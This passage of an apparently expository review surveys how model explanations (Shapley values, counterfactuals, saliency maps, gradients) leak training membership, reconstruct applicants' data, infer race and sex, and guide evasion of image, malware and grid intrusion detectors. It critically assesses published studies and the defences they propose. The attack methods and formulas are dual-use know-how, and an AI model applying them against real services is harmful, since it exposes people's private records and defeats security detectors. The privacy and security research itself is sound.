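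An attacker can also use these explanations to collect records they did not have. Each revealed record has no influence in some region of the input space. The attacker finds that region and queries there, so the explanation must rank a different record first. On the dog and fish data, this method recovered 1,790 of 1,800 training records. Each record was a list of 2,048 numbers computed from a photograph, not the photograph itself. On Adult and Hospital, which have far fewer features than records, the method recovered less than 5%. Submitting each revealed record as the next query worked better on those two datasets.

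In *On the antagonism of explainability and privacy*, Müssener, Suntaxi and colleagues (2026) studied seven common explanation methods whose output contains at least one unprocessed value from the training data. One of them, individual conditional expectation, draws a line for every training record to show how the prediction would change with, say, age. Another is DiCE, a counterfactual generator, set to return only real training records so that its suggestions are realistic. With that setting, the invented lender would show a refused applicant another customer's file. The researchers found that all seven methods allowed membership inference and that four also let an attacker extract training data.

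### Why average accuracy can mislead

When the attacker has to infer membership indirectly, the choice of measure can decide whether an attack looks dangerous. For example, two attacks might each be tested on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. Attack A is right about 60% of each group. It flags 600 members but also 400 non-members, so nobody it flags can be identified as a member with much confidence. Attack B recognises 50 members with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else, so it exposes 50 people even though its overall accuracy is only 51.25%.

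The true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate shows the difference between the attacks. Suppose the attacker accepts wrongly flagging 1% of non-members, or ten people. Attack A cannot distinguish its better guesses from its worse ones, so it can keep only one in 40 of its flags, chosen at random. Those include 15 members, or 1.5%. Attack B keeps its 50 certain cases and can add about ten more members by guessing at random, which brings it to 6%, compared with 1% for random guessing alone.

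Another common measure is the AUC, the probability that an attack ranks a random member above a random non-member. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking. Like accuracy, the AUC averages over everyone, so it can be low even when a small group is at high risk.

Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack by Ma and colleagues (not the team that copied graph models) that picks out records likely to be vulnerable before testing them. It needs only labels from the target model, because the attacker works out the feature importances independently. The attack has high precision but covers few people, so its success rate is a poor guide to the risk for the average person in the data.

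### The distance to a counterfactual

If training pushes the boundary away from members, their counterfactuals should also be further away. Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel (2022), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse*, used this idea to build an attack that needs only one counterfactual per person and no score or true label. The attacker measures the distance from the application to its counterfactual and concludes that the applicant is a member if that distance exceeds a threshold.

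Some applicants would be far from approval under any model, which a single threshold doesn't account for. A second version of the attack corrects for this. The attacker trains shadow models on data that excludes the applicant, gets a counterfactual from each, and measures how far the counterfactuals usually are from the applicant. An unusually large distance under the target model then suggests that the applicant was in its training data.

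Pawelczyk and colleagues tested both versions on neural networks trained on Adult, on HELOC (applications for credit secured on a home) and on hospital records of diabetic patients. They used three counterfactual generators: SCFE, which follows the model's gradient; GS, which searches at random in a growing region around the applicant; and CCHVAE, which uses a generative model to produce realistic suggestions. The results for the second version were:

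| Dataset | Generator | AUC | Members found at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | CCHVAE | 0.679 | 5.13% |
| HELOC | GS | 0.503 | 3.72% |
| HELOC | SCFE | 0.583 | 1.35% |
| Adult | CCHVAE | 0.507 | 1.34% |
| Adult | GS | 0.510 | 0.95% |
| Adult | SCFE | 0.499 | 1.58% |
| Diabetes | GS | 0.505 | 1.59% |
| Diabetes | SCFE | 0.505 | 1.13% |

On Adult and Diabetes, the attack performed close to guessing, and CCHVAE found no counterfactuals for the Diabetes data. Average measures such as AUC can miss an attack's success. For GS on HELOC, the AUC was at chance even though the attack found members at nearly four times the rate of guessing.

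The best result, 5.13% with CCHVAE on HELOC, required reversing the proposed rule, because members were *closer* to their counterfactuals than non-members were to theirs. Pawelczyk and colleagues explain that generative models tend to produce outputs resembling their own training data, and that this outweighed the effect of the boundary here. The generator itself was therefore probably leaking membership, and a lender could reduce that leak by changing the generator without retraining the credit model.

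Overfitting alone doesn't explain why the attack worked better on some datasets than others. The HELOC model was 100% accurate on its training records and 67% on new ones, while the diabetes model scored 91% and 53%. The gap was slightly larger for diabetes, where the attack barely worked.

On artificial data with many features, the distance attack beat attacks that used the model's error and the true label. This is surprising for the logistic regressions tested. In a linear model, the distance to the closest counterfactual is the raw score's distance from the pass mark, divided by a constant that is the same for everyone. Anyone who can see exact scores already has almost all of that information, so the advantage probably came from how the attack used it.

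Even a detection rate of 5.13% is less alarming if few of the candidates are members. If half of them are, about 84% of the people the attack flags are in the training data. If only 100 out of 10,000 are, the attack finds about five of them and wrongly flags 99 other people. An attacker therefore gains most by starting with a short list of likely members, such as the known customers of one bank.

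### Altering what the explanation highlights

In *Please Tell Me More* (2024), Liu, Wu and colleagues describe an attacker who changes, in stages, the image regions that an explanation ranks as most or least important, and resubmits the image after each change. The attacker records the model's falling confidence as a curve, and a classifier trained on curves from shadow models predicts whether the image was in the training data. The model's confidence tends to fall more for training images when their important features change.

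In a representative test on CIFAR-100 with seven explanation methods, Oksuz and colleagues report AUCs of about 0.915 to 0.931. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack found 2.2% to 3.7% of the training set's members, at least 22 times as many as guessing would.

These figures overstate what the explanations contributed, because much of the gain remained when Liu and colleagues altered segments of the image without using any explanation. The seven methods also produced similar results despite working very differently, which supports the same conclusion. The additional leakage from the explanations is therefore much smaller than the gap between 0.93 and guessing.

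The seven methods included SmoothGrad and LIME, which had resisted attack by Shokri and colleagues. Their inclusion doesn't settle whether either method reveals whose records trained a model, because the later attack also did well without either of them.

### Attacks that read only the explanation

*DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by training its attack on explanations alone, without labels or scores. The paper tests the attack on 15 explanation methods and three image datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB, a collection of traffic signs). The methods range from plain gradients to LIME, SHAP and a method that explains a prediction with representative examples. With default settings, they leaked up to 74.9% more membership information than Liu and colleagues' attack had revealed.

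An attack of this kind shows that explanations contain membership information, but not that they add to what the scores already reveal. If a service returns both, the explanations could add much less risk than the attack's success suggests.

A defence that protects only a model's confidence scores can leave its explanations exposed. *MemGuard*, by Jia, Salem and colleagues, aims to stop attackers who train a classifier on those scores. It disguises the scores so that they mislead the classifier, much as an evasion attack misleads a deployed model. If the service still computes its explanations from the undisguised model, they are as informative as before. MemGuard could interfere with Liu and colleagues' attack, which uses the scores after every alteration to the input, but it would not stop an attack that doesn't use scores.

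Ben Hmida and colleagues looked for the properties that make an explanation reveal whether a record was in the training data, so that a service could change those properties and leave the rest of the explanation intact. They identified three: attributions concentrated on a few features, extreme gradient values, and explanations that change sharply when the input changes slightly. To reduce the leakage, they capped extreme attributions, masked some of them, and added noise adjusted to the explanation's sensitivity. These methods cut leakage by 46.5% to 95% and made the explanations less useful by no more than 3.3% on average. Combining the methods gave the best balance between privacy and usefulness.

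For a service that must provide explanations, this is an easy improvement that doesn't require retraining the model. But the percentages measure how well particular attacks did, and a better attack could recover some of what was hidden. Liu and colleagues' attack was the strongest of its kind until *DeepLeak* improved on it. The tests also covered only images, so they provide little evidence about a lender's explanations, which may have twenty attributions instead of thousands.

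### Adding counterfactuals to an existing attack

Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues (2026), in *Explanations Leak*, come closer to measuring marginal leakage. Their attacker queries the service, trains shadow models on the replies, and trains a classifier to tell members from non-members. They ran the attack once with the model's scores alone and once with scores and counterfactuals. One of their datasets contained 14,980 electroencephalogram (EEG) readings of brain activity, each with 14 features, and the target network predicted whether the person's eyes were open. According to Oksuz and colleagues, counterfactuals raised the attack's accuracy from 58% to 77%, and its recall (the share of members it found) by the same amount.

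The gain is surprisingly large for data with so few features, given how badly the earlier attacks did on Adult. The generator may partly explain this, because Ezzeddine and colleagues built it from the target's own training data. Its suggestions could therefore reveal something about those records directly, as CCHVAE's apparently did. They left out Pawelczyk and colleagues' distance threshold as a comparison, arguing that its performance depends too heavily on the generator and on how the features are scaled.

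Accuracy of 77% is also hard to translate into a risk for individuals. If half the tested records were members, an attack with 77% accuracy and 77% recall would wrongly flag 23% of non-members as members. It might still identify a few records with near certainty, but accuracy and recall don't measure that. A member here is also a single set of readings rather than a patient's whole file.

Ezzeddine and colleagues combined differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the effect of any single record, with active learning, in which the developer starts with a tenth of the training data and repeatedly adds the 50 records about which the model is least certain. Records the developer never uses cannot be members, so a smaller training set exposes fewer people. Oksuz and colleagues note that differential privacy reduced the leakage but made the model less useful. Active learning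 could also leave a higher proportion of vulnerable people in the training set, because the records that are difficult for a model are often the ones that membership attacks identify most easily.

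## Can an explanation expose the person it was written for?

An explanation can expose the person who asked for it, because the service computes it from their data, and anyone who obtains it can try to reconstruct that data. Membership inference can harm only the people whose records trained the model, but this risk extends to someone who applied years after training ended. Researchers have studied these attacks less than the others. Of the 25 studies that Oksuz and colleagues reviewed, only four tried to reconstruct an input or infer one of its features.

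### Running the calculation backwards

Suppose a stranger's report from the invented lender leaks. It contains three Shapley values but not the stranger's answers on the form. Because the lender's model is linear, the attacker can work back from each value to the answer behind it:

$$s_i = w_i(x_i - \mu_i) \quad\Rightarrow\quad x_i = \mu_i + \frac{s_i}{w_i}$$

Here s_i is the Shapley value, w_i the weight, x_i the stranger's answer and μ_i the average.

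| Feature | Attribution in the report | Weight | Average | Recovered answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (£000) | +12 | 0.8 | 40 | 55 |
| Debt (£000) | −6 | −1.5 | 10 | 14 |
| Years in current job | −8 | 2 | 5 | 1 |

An attacker who doesn't know the weights and averages can work them out from two applications of their own, as an attacker copying the model would.

The stranger's score of 55 would not have been enough to work out their income, debt and time in the job. Someone with average debt, five years in the job and an income of £37,500 would also have scored 55. The score gives only one equation for three unknowns. When attackers copy a model, an explanation mostly saves them queries, but here it gives them information about the stranger that no number of queries could provide.

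An attacker can't recover everything from the report. A feature with a weight of zero always gets an attribution of zero, whatever the applicant wrote. If the lender rounded its attributions to whole points, each worth £1,250 of income, the attacker would know the income only to within about £625.

### Reports from commercial explanation tools

In *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values*, Luo, Jiang and Xiao (2022) tried to do the same with nonlinear models. They trained neural networks, support-vector machines and two kinds of tree ensemble on six datasets, including census, credit-card and hospital records. They tested three companies' explanation methods by deploying their own models on Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure and running IBM's explanation toolkit on their own computer. They did not attack any other customer's model.

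An exact Shapley value requires running the model on every subset of the features, so commercial tools estimate it. Google's service sampled at most 50 orders in which features could be added, while the Microsoft and IBM tools fitted a regression. The estimates contain noise, which limits what an attacker can learn. If the Shapley values and the noise both follow normal distributions, Luo and colleagues calculate that an attribution carries this many bits of information about its feature:

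$$I(x_i; s_i) = \frac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_\epsilon^2}$$

σ_s is the standard deviation of the feature's Shapley values and σ_ε that of the noise. If the lender's income attributions had a standard deviation of 8 points and the noise 1 point, the report would carry three bits, enough to place the income in one of eight equally likely bands. The leak disappears only when the attribution is all noise, and then it is useless to the applicant too. The formula ignores the effect of the other features on s_i, so it probably overstates the leak in models where features interact.

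Luo and colleagues tested two attackers. The first has records of people similar to the victim, as a rival bank would. It submits them to the service, collects the Shapley values, and trains a small neural network to turn Shapley values back into records. The network then converts the Shapley values in the victim's report into an estimate of the victim's record.

The second attacker has no data and submits random applications. To estimate the victim's income, the attacker finds the random applications whose income attributions are closest to the victim's and averages their incomes. If those incomes cover more than 40% of the possible range, the attacker gives up on income and moves to the next feature.

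With 100 queries, the first attacker's estimates were off by about 10% of a feature's range on average, and the second's by about 14%. If incomes run from zero to £200,000, an error of 10% is £20,000, so these are rough estimates rather than recovered records. They are still much better than random guesses. For a neural network trained on Adult, the first attacker's average error was 7.7%, compared with 19.3% for values drawn at random from real records. Guessing each feature's median every time would do better than random draws, but it could at most halve their error, to about 9.7%, so the Shapley values did add something. Luo and colleagues did not test an attacker who had the victim's score and similar records but no Shapley values, which is the comparison needed to measure marginal leakage.

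The second attacker gave up on many features. The table shows the share of features this attacker estimated after 100 queries.

| Dataset | Neural network | Support-vector machine | Random forest | Gradient-boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-card customers | 59% | 56% | 45% | 47% |
| Diabetic patients | 39% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| Truck failures | 78% | 90% | 31% | 29% |
| Insurance customers | 95% | 61% | 32% | 30% |

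Luo and colleagues call this the success rate, but it counts every estimate the attacker was willing to make, right or wrong. The rate also varied with the tool. For the neural network trained on credit-card data, it was 80% with Google's service, 69% with Microsoft's and 64% with IBM's, possibly because the regression leaves more noise.

The features that most affect the model's predictions are the easiest to recover. In the credit-card data, the first attacker's error was 6.4% for a feature whose correlation with the model's output was 0.87, and 28.1% for one whose correlation was 0.06. An applicant's most private answer may be safe if it has little effect on the prediction.

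Smooth models also leak more than jagged ones. A tree ensemble's output changes in steps, so many different incomes can have nearly the same attribution. Dropout, which discourages a neural network from memorising its training data, generally made these attacks more accurate because it smooths the model. A developer who uses dropout to protect the people in the training data could expose later applicants to more accurate attacks.

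The attack's success also depends on the explanation method. On Adult, the first attacker's error was 18.8% with LIME, hardly better than random draws, and 15.3% with DeepLIFT, which compares a neural network's activity on an input with its activity on a reference input. Luo and colleagues designed the attack for Shapley values, so one built for LIME might do better.

These attacks require the victim's report and the ability to query the same model. Luo and colleagues suggest that a company might send unprotected explanations to an outside firm for analysis, or that customers might post theirs on social media. Both are plausible, but the experiments assumed the attacker already had the report. The attack is also useful only if the report omits the victim's data. IBM's demonstration reports and those of the SHAP software library print the features beside their Shapley values, so an attacker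 who gets one has nothing left to infer. The attack matters most when a company has removed the applicant's answers and treats the rest of the report as harmless.

### When recovery is exact

Toma and Kikuchi, in *Mitigation and Evaluation the Risk of Feature Inference Attack*, prove that an attacker can recover every feature without error if the model is linear, the attacker uses linear regression to infer features from Shapley values, and the attacker has more records than the model has features. Every weight must also be nonzero, because an unused feature doesn't affect the Shapley values. The attacker in the worked example needed only two applications because they assumed that each attribution depends only on its own feature. Without that assumption, the regression has more coefficients to fit and needs more records.

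Toma and Kikuchi confirmed the result on the Adult dataset. With 1,600 records to learn from, the attacker recovered all 14 features of the test records. A logistic regression is equally exposed if the service explains the model's raw score, which is linear, rather than the probability.

The attacker has to choose a suitable method. On a small artificial dataset, linear regression trained on Shapley values recovered a linear model's inputs exactly. A decision tree trained on the same values was off by 1.0 on average, for features that mostly lay between −1 and 2. This is a minor obstacle in practice, because an attacker can test several methods on their own records before using one on the victim's report.

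For nonlinear models, Toma and Kikuchi's results are less favourable to the attacker. They repeated both of Luo and colleagues' attacks on the Adult dataset, and counted an estimate as a success only if it was correct or close enough. More random queries did not help the attacker who had no data, although Luo and colleagues had found modest improvements. Part of the difference may arise because Toma and Kikuchi turned each category, such as an occupation, into a separate yes-or-no column. This expanded 14 features to 119, and the attack could return values between yes and no, which no real person would have. Like Luo and colleagues, they assume that the attacker already has someone else's Shapley values.

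### Inferring race and sex

Duddu and Boutet (2022), in *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Model Explanations*, tried to infer people's race and sex from model explanations. The attacker collects explanations for people whose race and sex are known, trains a classifier to predict those attributes from the explanations, and applies it to explanations for other people. They tested four attribution methods on the Adult and COMPAS datasets, a survey of law students and a set of credit-card records.

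They measured success with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged people who have the attribute) and recall (the share of people with the attribute whom the attack flags). When race and sex were among the model's inputs, the attack sometimes worked almost perfectly. On COMPAS, with Integrated Gradients, the F1 score for race was 1.00, compared with 0.69 for an earlier attack that used only predictions. The attack reached 0.99 using the attribution for race alone. This is unsurprising because a feature with two possible values tends to produce two distinguishable groups of attributions.

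Duddu and Boutet then removed race and sex from the model's inputs. The attack's F1 score still averaged 0.83 for race and 0.77 for sex. They conclude that explanations reveal more than predictions do, but the figures in their table, which uses Integrated Gradients, give little support for that conclusion when the attribute is not an input.

| Dataset | Race, from explanations | Race, from predictions | Sex, from explanations | Sex, from predictions |
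|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| COMPAS | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Credit card | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Law students | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

Differences of a few hundredths between these scores mean little. When Duddu and Boutet gave the attacker predictions as well as explanations, its score for inferring sex on the Adult dataset fell from 0.82 to 0.69. The attacker could have ignored the predictions, so the fall reflects how well its classifier happened to train.

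High F1 scores can also come from guessing. If 90% of the people in a dataset are of one race, an attacker who assigns that race to everybody has a precision of 0.9, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.95. Duddu and Boutet don't report the score for this strategy. On the credit-card data, precision for race stayed at about 0.70 while recall varied between 0.91 and 0.98 across the four methods, as would happen if an attacker picked people at random and 70% of them had the attribute. Guessing can't explain the perfect score on COMPAS. Without race as an input, precision there was only 0.57, so most people in the data can't have belonged to the group the attack was meant to identify.

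When race was never an input, an explanation can reveal it only through the other features. If the lender's model used postcodes, an attribution of −6 for postcode might reveal the applicant's district, which might suggest their race. An attacker who already has the application can see the postcode, and the explanation cannot add anything about the applicant's race because it is calculated from data the attacker holds.

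This affects how realistic each version of the attack is. Where race was an input, the attacker sees other people's explanations as they leave the service but can't submit those people's records, so the attack requires interception or a leak. Where race was not an input, Duddu and Boutet let the attacker choose what to submit, which any customer of a public service could do. But an attacker who can submit the victim's other data already has it and could infer race from it directly. Even without race as an input, a risk remains if someone steals a report that omits the rest of the application.

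### Rebuilding a face

Saliency maps pose a similar problem for photographs. Zhao and colleagues studied classifiers that recognise emotions from pictures of faces. A prediction is a probability for each of seven emotions, and two smiling people can get almost the same numbers. An attacker can use faces from another source to train a second network that turns the classifier's outputs back into pictures. With predictions alone, the reconstructions were poor and looked much the same for different people.

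A saliency map shows where the mouth, eyes and edges of the face affected the prediction, so it reveals part of the face's layout. Giving the attacker one map along with the prediction made the reconstructions much closer to the original photographs, and giving several maps improved them further. Only the attacker's information changed between these tests, so they are better evidence of how much explanations add to the leakage than most of the experiments on tabular data. However, a closer reconstruction doesn't necessarily identify anyone, and the attacker needs similar faces to train on.

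According to Oksuz and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues assume that the attacker gets the victim's prediction and explanation by taking them from breached storage, intercepting them or finding them on social media. An attacker with access to the storage might find the photographs there too, so the attack would matter more to a company that deletes photographs for privacy but keeps the saliency maps for its records.

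Attackers who had to derive their own explanations also got better pictures. They didn't have the victim's photograph, so they had to estimate its saliency map from the prediction, and this estimate contained no new information about the victim. The improvement therefore came from using the prediction better, which suggests that the attack with predictions alone was not as strong as it could have been.

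### Exposing someone else

A counterfactual may expose someone in the training data who is neither the applicant nor the attacker. Goethals and colleagues showed that when the counterfactual is a real training record, the person who receives it may be able to work out whose record it is. They called this an explanation linkage attack.

Suppose the invented lender also records age, occupation and postcode. It refuses an applicant and shows her the record of the most similar customer it approved: a 34-year-old dental nurse in the applicant's postcode, six years in the job, with an income of £41,000 and debts of £9,000. The record doesn't include a name, but few people share that age, occupation and postcode. The applicant may recognise the customer as a neighbour, or find her on a professional networking site, and so learn her income and debts.

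This attacker needs only the explanation that the lender sends to every refused applicant, not a stolen report or any mathematics. She could also choose her victim by applying with the neighbour's age, occupation and postcode and an income too low to pass. The most similar approved record might well be the neighbour's. Unlike the other victims in this section, the neighbour has to be in the lender's data, but the attacker learns what the neighbour's record contains, not merely that it is there.

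The attack depends on the service returning real records. According to Müssener and colleagues, developers who use the counterfactual generator DiCE usually set it to do so. But the three generators that Pawelczyk and colleagues tested all construct artificial records. An artificial record can resemble a real person, but the recipient has no reason to think that the income it lists is anyone's real income.

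Müssener and colleagues' comparison of seven explanation methods helps show which other methods carry the same risk. The methods differ in whether they keep one person's values together.

| Method | What it outputs from the training data |
|---|---|
| Partial dependence plot | The values of one feature, each with an average prediction |
| Accumulated local effects | Values that divide one feature into equal-sized groups |
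| Individual conditional expectation | One line per training record, for one feature |
| SHAP dependence plot | One point per training record, pairing a feature's value with its Shapley value |
| Nearest neighbours | Whole records similar to the applicant's |
| Counterfactuals restricted to training data | Whole records with the opposite outcome |
| Prototypes and criticisms | Whole records that are typical of the data, or that the typical ones represent badly |

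Linkage requires several facts about the same person, so the last three methods are the most vulnerable to it. A plot of one feature can still identify someone if their value is extreme. For example, a partial dependence plot whose income axis ends at £412,000 reveals that someone in the data earns that much, and in a small town people might guess who. Müssener and colleagues did not test linkage, so their experiments don't show how often an attacker could attach a name to the values these explanations reveal.

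A published SHAP dependence plot would also make a leaked individual report more dangerous. Each point on the plot pairs a real income with its Shapley value, and the attackers in Luo and colleagues' study had to collect such pairs through their own queries. If the lender published a plot for each feature, anyone with a stranger's report could estimate the stranger's answers without querying the lender.

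## Do explanations make it easier to fool or poison a model?

An attacker who wants to fool a model needs only one altered input that produces a wrong answer, not a copy of the model or anyone's private record. The right alteration is hard to find. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and most small changes to them don't change the prediction.

An explanation ranks the features that drove a model's decision, which narrows an attacker's search for what to change. Pachl and colleagues describe attacks that change only the pixels or features an explanation marks as important. These attacks still succeed often, but they alter fewer pixels and need less computation. The approach also works outside images. Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022) report in *Explainable Machine Learning for Computer Security Applications* that, in two-player computer games, Wu and colleagues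 used saliency maps to find which of their own player's moves most influenced the opposing program, then changed those moves to mislead it.

The ranking can also mislead an attacker, because a feature's contribution to a past decision differs from its power to change the next one. Suppose an applicant to the invented lender earns the average income of £40,000. Their income gets a Shapley value of zero because it contributed nothing to the gap between their score and the average score. Yet claiming another £10,000 would raise their score by 8 points. The gradient avoids this problem because its entry for income is 0.8 whatever the applicant earns.

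None of this saves an attacker much on a form with three features, since four scores are enough to recover the lender's model. The savings matter when the input has thousands of features.

### What a gradient saves

As in data-free copying, an attacker without the gradient has to estimate it from the model's outputs. One common method adds a small random change to the image and queries the model, then subtracts the same change from the original image and queries again. The difference between the two outputs shows how steeply the output rises in that direction. The attacker repeats this for B random directions and averages them, giving more weight to the steeper ones:

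$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{2\delta B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\left[f(x + \delta u_b) - f(x - \delta u_b)\right]u_b$$

Here u_b is a random direction, δ is the size of the change, and ĝ is the estimated gradient. The average approaches the direction of the true gradient very slowly because, in 150,528 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient, typically with only about 1/390 of its length along it. The attacker also needs a new estimate after each step, since the gradient changes with the image.

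A service that returns gradient explanations supplies the answer in one reply. Quan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2022) measured how much this helps in *On the amplification of security and privacy risks by post-hoc explanations*, which also covers copying and membership inference. Their attacker mixes the explanation into every test direction:

$$u_b = \sqrt{\lambda}\,u + \sqrt{1-\lambda}\,e$$

In this formula, u is random and e is the explanation scaled to length one. The number λ ranges from 0, where the attacker relies completely on the explanation, to 1, where they ignore it.

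Quan and colleagues explain the benefit as a reduction in variance, meaning how widely the estimates scatter from one set of random directions to another. With no explanation, the total variance is

$$\frac{n+1}{B}\,\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert^2$$

where n is the number of input features. More features make the estimate noisier, and the attacker can compensate only by making more queries. At λ = 0 the variance is zero, because every query tests the same direction.

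The disadvantage is that the explanation may point the wrong way. Quan and colleagues calculate the resulting bias as

$$(1-\lambda)^2\,\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert^2\,(1-\cos^2\theta)$$

where θ is the angle between the explanation and the true gradient. The bias is zero if the two line up. Otherwise, extra queries don't reduce it, since B does not appear in the formula.

This argument explains why a gradient helps, but only an experiment can show how much. Quan and colleagues set λ to 0.9 in their experiments, which by their formula reduces the variance by less than a fifth. The formula also fixes the scale of the random changes at one for convenience, although the benefit depends on the size of those changes relative to the explanation.

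### Tests on photographs

Quan and colleagues attacked ResNet-50, an image classifier they had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The attacker could submit any image and see the model's output and an explanation, but not its parameters. In the easier of two settings, the model returned probabilities and any wrong label counted as a success. The altered image had to stay within a distance of 1.25 of the original, measured across all pixels. The table gives the success rate when the attacker mixed the explanation directly into the test directions.

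| Explanation returned | 1,000 queries | 4,000 queries | 8,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7% | 10% | 20% |
| Gradient | 76.7% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| SmoothGrad | 26.7% | 26.7% | 26.7% |
| Integrated Gradients | 23.3% | 23.3% | 23.3% |

Quan and colleagues report that all three explanations cut the number of queries needed for a given success rate by more than a factor of ten. For SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, this holds only for modest success rates, because the attack stops improving almost at once. Both methods average many gradients, so they point close to, but not exactly along, the true gradient, and more queries do not remove this bias. By 8,000 queries, the attacker using Integrated Gradients succeeded only slightly more often than the one with no explanation.

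The sample was probably small. Quan and colleagues describe attacks on 100 photographs, but a success rate of 6.7% is impossible with 100. Most of the figures in the table fit a sample of 30, in which each photograph would count for more than three percentage points. The plain gradient's advantage is far too large for the sample size to matter, but the gap between SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients may be a single photograph.

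Grad-CAM highlights whole regions of an image, and Guided Backprop alters the gradient to produce a cleaner picture. Their explanations look so different from the gradient that mixing them in made the attack worse than using no explanation. The attacker did better by tuning a surrogate model until both its predictions and its explanations matched the target's, then using it to guide the search. This requires knowing which explanation method the service uses. The surrogate cut the number of queries by a factor of two or three for Grad-CAM, Guided Backprop and Integrated Gradients, and by a factor of ten for SmoothGrad.

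A service may also return only absolute values, since these can make a clearer map. This map shows which pixels matter but not whether to brighten or darken them. The attacker can still concentrate the random changes on the important pixels. This reduced the number of queries by a factor of three to five when the map came from gradients, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients. It helped little with LIME, Grad-CAM and Guided Backprop.

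### Would a surrogate do as well?

An attacker can also compute explanations on a surrogate model, as Zhao and colleagues did when the target came with none. An image that fools one classifier often fools another, so the surrogate's gradient might be good enough for attacking the target.

In Quan and colleagues' harder setting, the service returned only its top label, and the attacker wanted a particular wrong one. The attacker started from an image that already had that label and moved it step by step towards the original photograph. The attack succeeded once the distance between the two fell to 12.5, a change Quan and colleagues judged imperceptible. QEBA, one of the attacks they used for comparison, takes its gradients from five surrogate models and does not use the target's explanations.

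| What guides the search | 1,000 queries | 4,000 queries | 8,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 1.7% | 5.1% | 18.6% |
| Gradients of five surrogates (QEBA) | 1.7% | 6.8% | 39.0% |
| Target's gradient | 61.0% | 98.3% | 100% |
| Target's SmoothGrad | 68.8% | 96.6% | 98.3% |
| Target's Integrated Gradients | 23.8% | 57.6% | 76.3% |
| Target's gradient, absolute values | 1.7% | 8.5% | 55.9% |
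| Target's Integrated Gradients, absolute values | 1.7% | 6.8% | 32.2% |

The surrogates doubled the success rate at 8,000 queries but made almost no difference before that. Attacks using the target's own gradient succeeded nearly every time after 4,000 queries. The test also somewhat favored the surrogates, because they included another ResNet-50, the same design as the target. An attacker facing a detector trained on private data would usually have worse surrogates.

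SmoothGrad did as well here as the plain gradient, although it had stalled in the easier setting. The permitted change was ten times larger here, which may have let the attack succeed with a less accurate direction. Smoothing gradients before a service releases them is therefore not a reliable defense.

The comparison is imperfect because QEBA differs from the other attacks in more than the source of its gradients. How an attacker uses a gradient can matter a great deal. In Quan and colleagues' tests, the success rate at 4,000 queries was 98.3% when the attacker used the target's gradients directly, but 12.0% when the attacker used them to tune a surrogate and searched with its help. A cleaner test would run the direct attack twice, once with the target's gradient as e and once with a surrogate's.

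Even so, the results suggest that the danger depends on what the service releases. A signed gradient of the target, even a smoothed one, helped an attacker far more than five surrogates did. At 8,000 queries, the absolute values of Integrated Gradients helped slightly less than the surrogates, so releasing only those values might add little to the danger.

In their other comparison, with an older attack called P-RGFD, Quan and colleagues gave both attacks the target's explanations. The comparison shows which attack makes better use of an explanation, but it doesn't help answer this question because it doesn't show how well an attacker could do without one. They also acknowledge that these attacks need more work to be practical, especially where access to the model is limited.

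### Detectors of malware and intrusions

Photographs are easy to attack because any pixel can take almost any value. Malware authors have less freedom because a carelessly altered program may stop running, and network traffic has to follow the rules of its protocol. An attacker in these settings therefore needs features that are both important to the model and easy to change.

Nadeem and colleagues give an example, although they meant it as a lesson in debugging. They trained a tree ensemble to recognise traffic from botnets (networks of hijacked computers), and it reached a balanced accuracy of 86.4%. SHAP showed that the model relied strongly on the time at which each connection started and on the port numbers at either end. Start times are useless for recognising future attacks, because every new connection starts at a time that isn't in the training data. The source port is usually an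 arbitrary number chosen by the sender's computer. A botnet operator who saw this explanation would know to change the start times and source ports, which have no effect on what the malware does, though a developer who saw it first could remove both features.

According to Nadeem and colleagues, Demetrio and colleagues used an explanation method, Integrated Gradients, in an actual attack. They applied it to a classifier of program files to see how much importance the classifier gave each field, and identified a few bytes in the file header that an attacker could change to evade detection. Integrated Gradients requires the model's derivatives, which an outsider cannot compute without the model or a copy. The attack therefore shows that explanation methods help someone who already has a model to examine, but it doesn't measure what that person would gain if the classifier's owner released explanations.

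Many model owners have no reason to show their explanations to attackers. Explanations of an intrusion detector's alarms go to the analysts who guard the network, and the sender of the suspicious traffic normally sees nothing. A lender, however, sends its explanation to the applicant, who may be dishonest. Consumer products are also more exposed than intrusion detectors. Nadeem and colleagues describe several systems that tell Android users why an app was blocked, based on features such as the permissions it requests. A malware author could install one of these products, submit their own app and read the warning.

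Sánchez Collado (2026), in *Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids*, considers how explanations from electricity networks might reach an attacker. European law classes AI in critical infrastructure as high-risk and requires transparency, so external auditors and the firms that install these systems may receive explanations too. Sánchez Collado expects the attackers to be persistent, well funded and often backed by a state, and so able to exploit any leaked information.

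The dissertation, which Sánchez Collado defended in April 2026, tests attacks in a laboratory built to resemble parts of a real grid. The targets include intrusion detectors, models that classify disturbances in the power supply, and industrial cameras. One attack evades a detector for Modbus, a protocol used by industrial controllers, and others poison the detectors' training data. Some of the poisoning experiments are more realistic because they work with real traffic instead of altering the model's input features directly. Sánchez Collado concludes that explanations reduce an attacker's uncertainty, guide changes to the input and make poisoning more efficient.

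These attackers are also best able to manage without the target's explanations. A state that can steal an auditor's files might find the model's documentation or training data among them, and it can afford to build good surrogate models. For such an attacker, the marginal leakage from explanations could be small even when an attack guided by them works very well.

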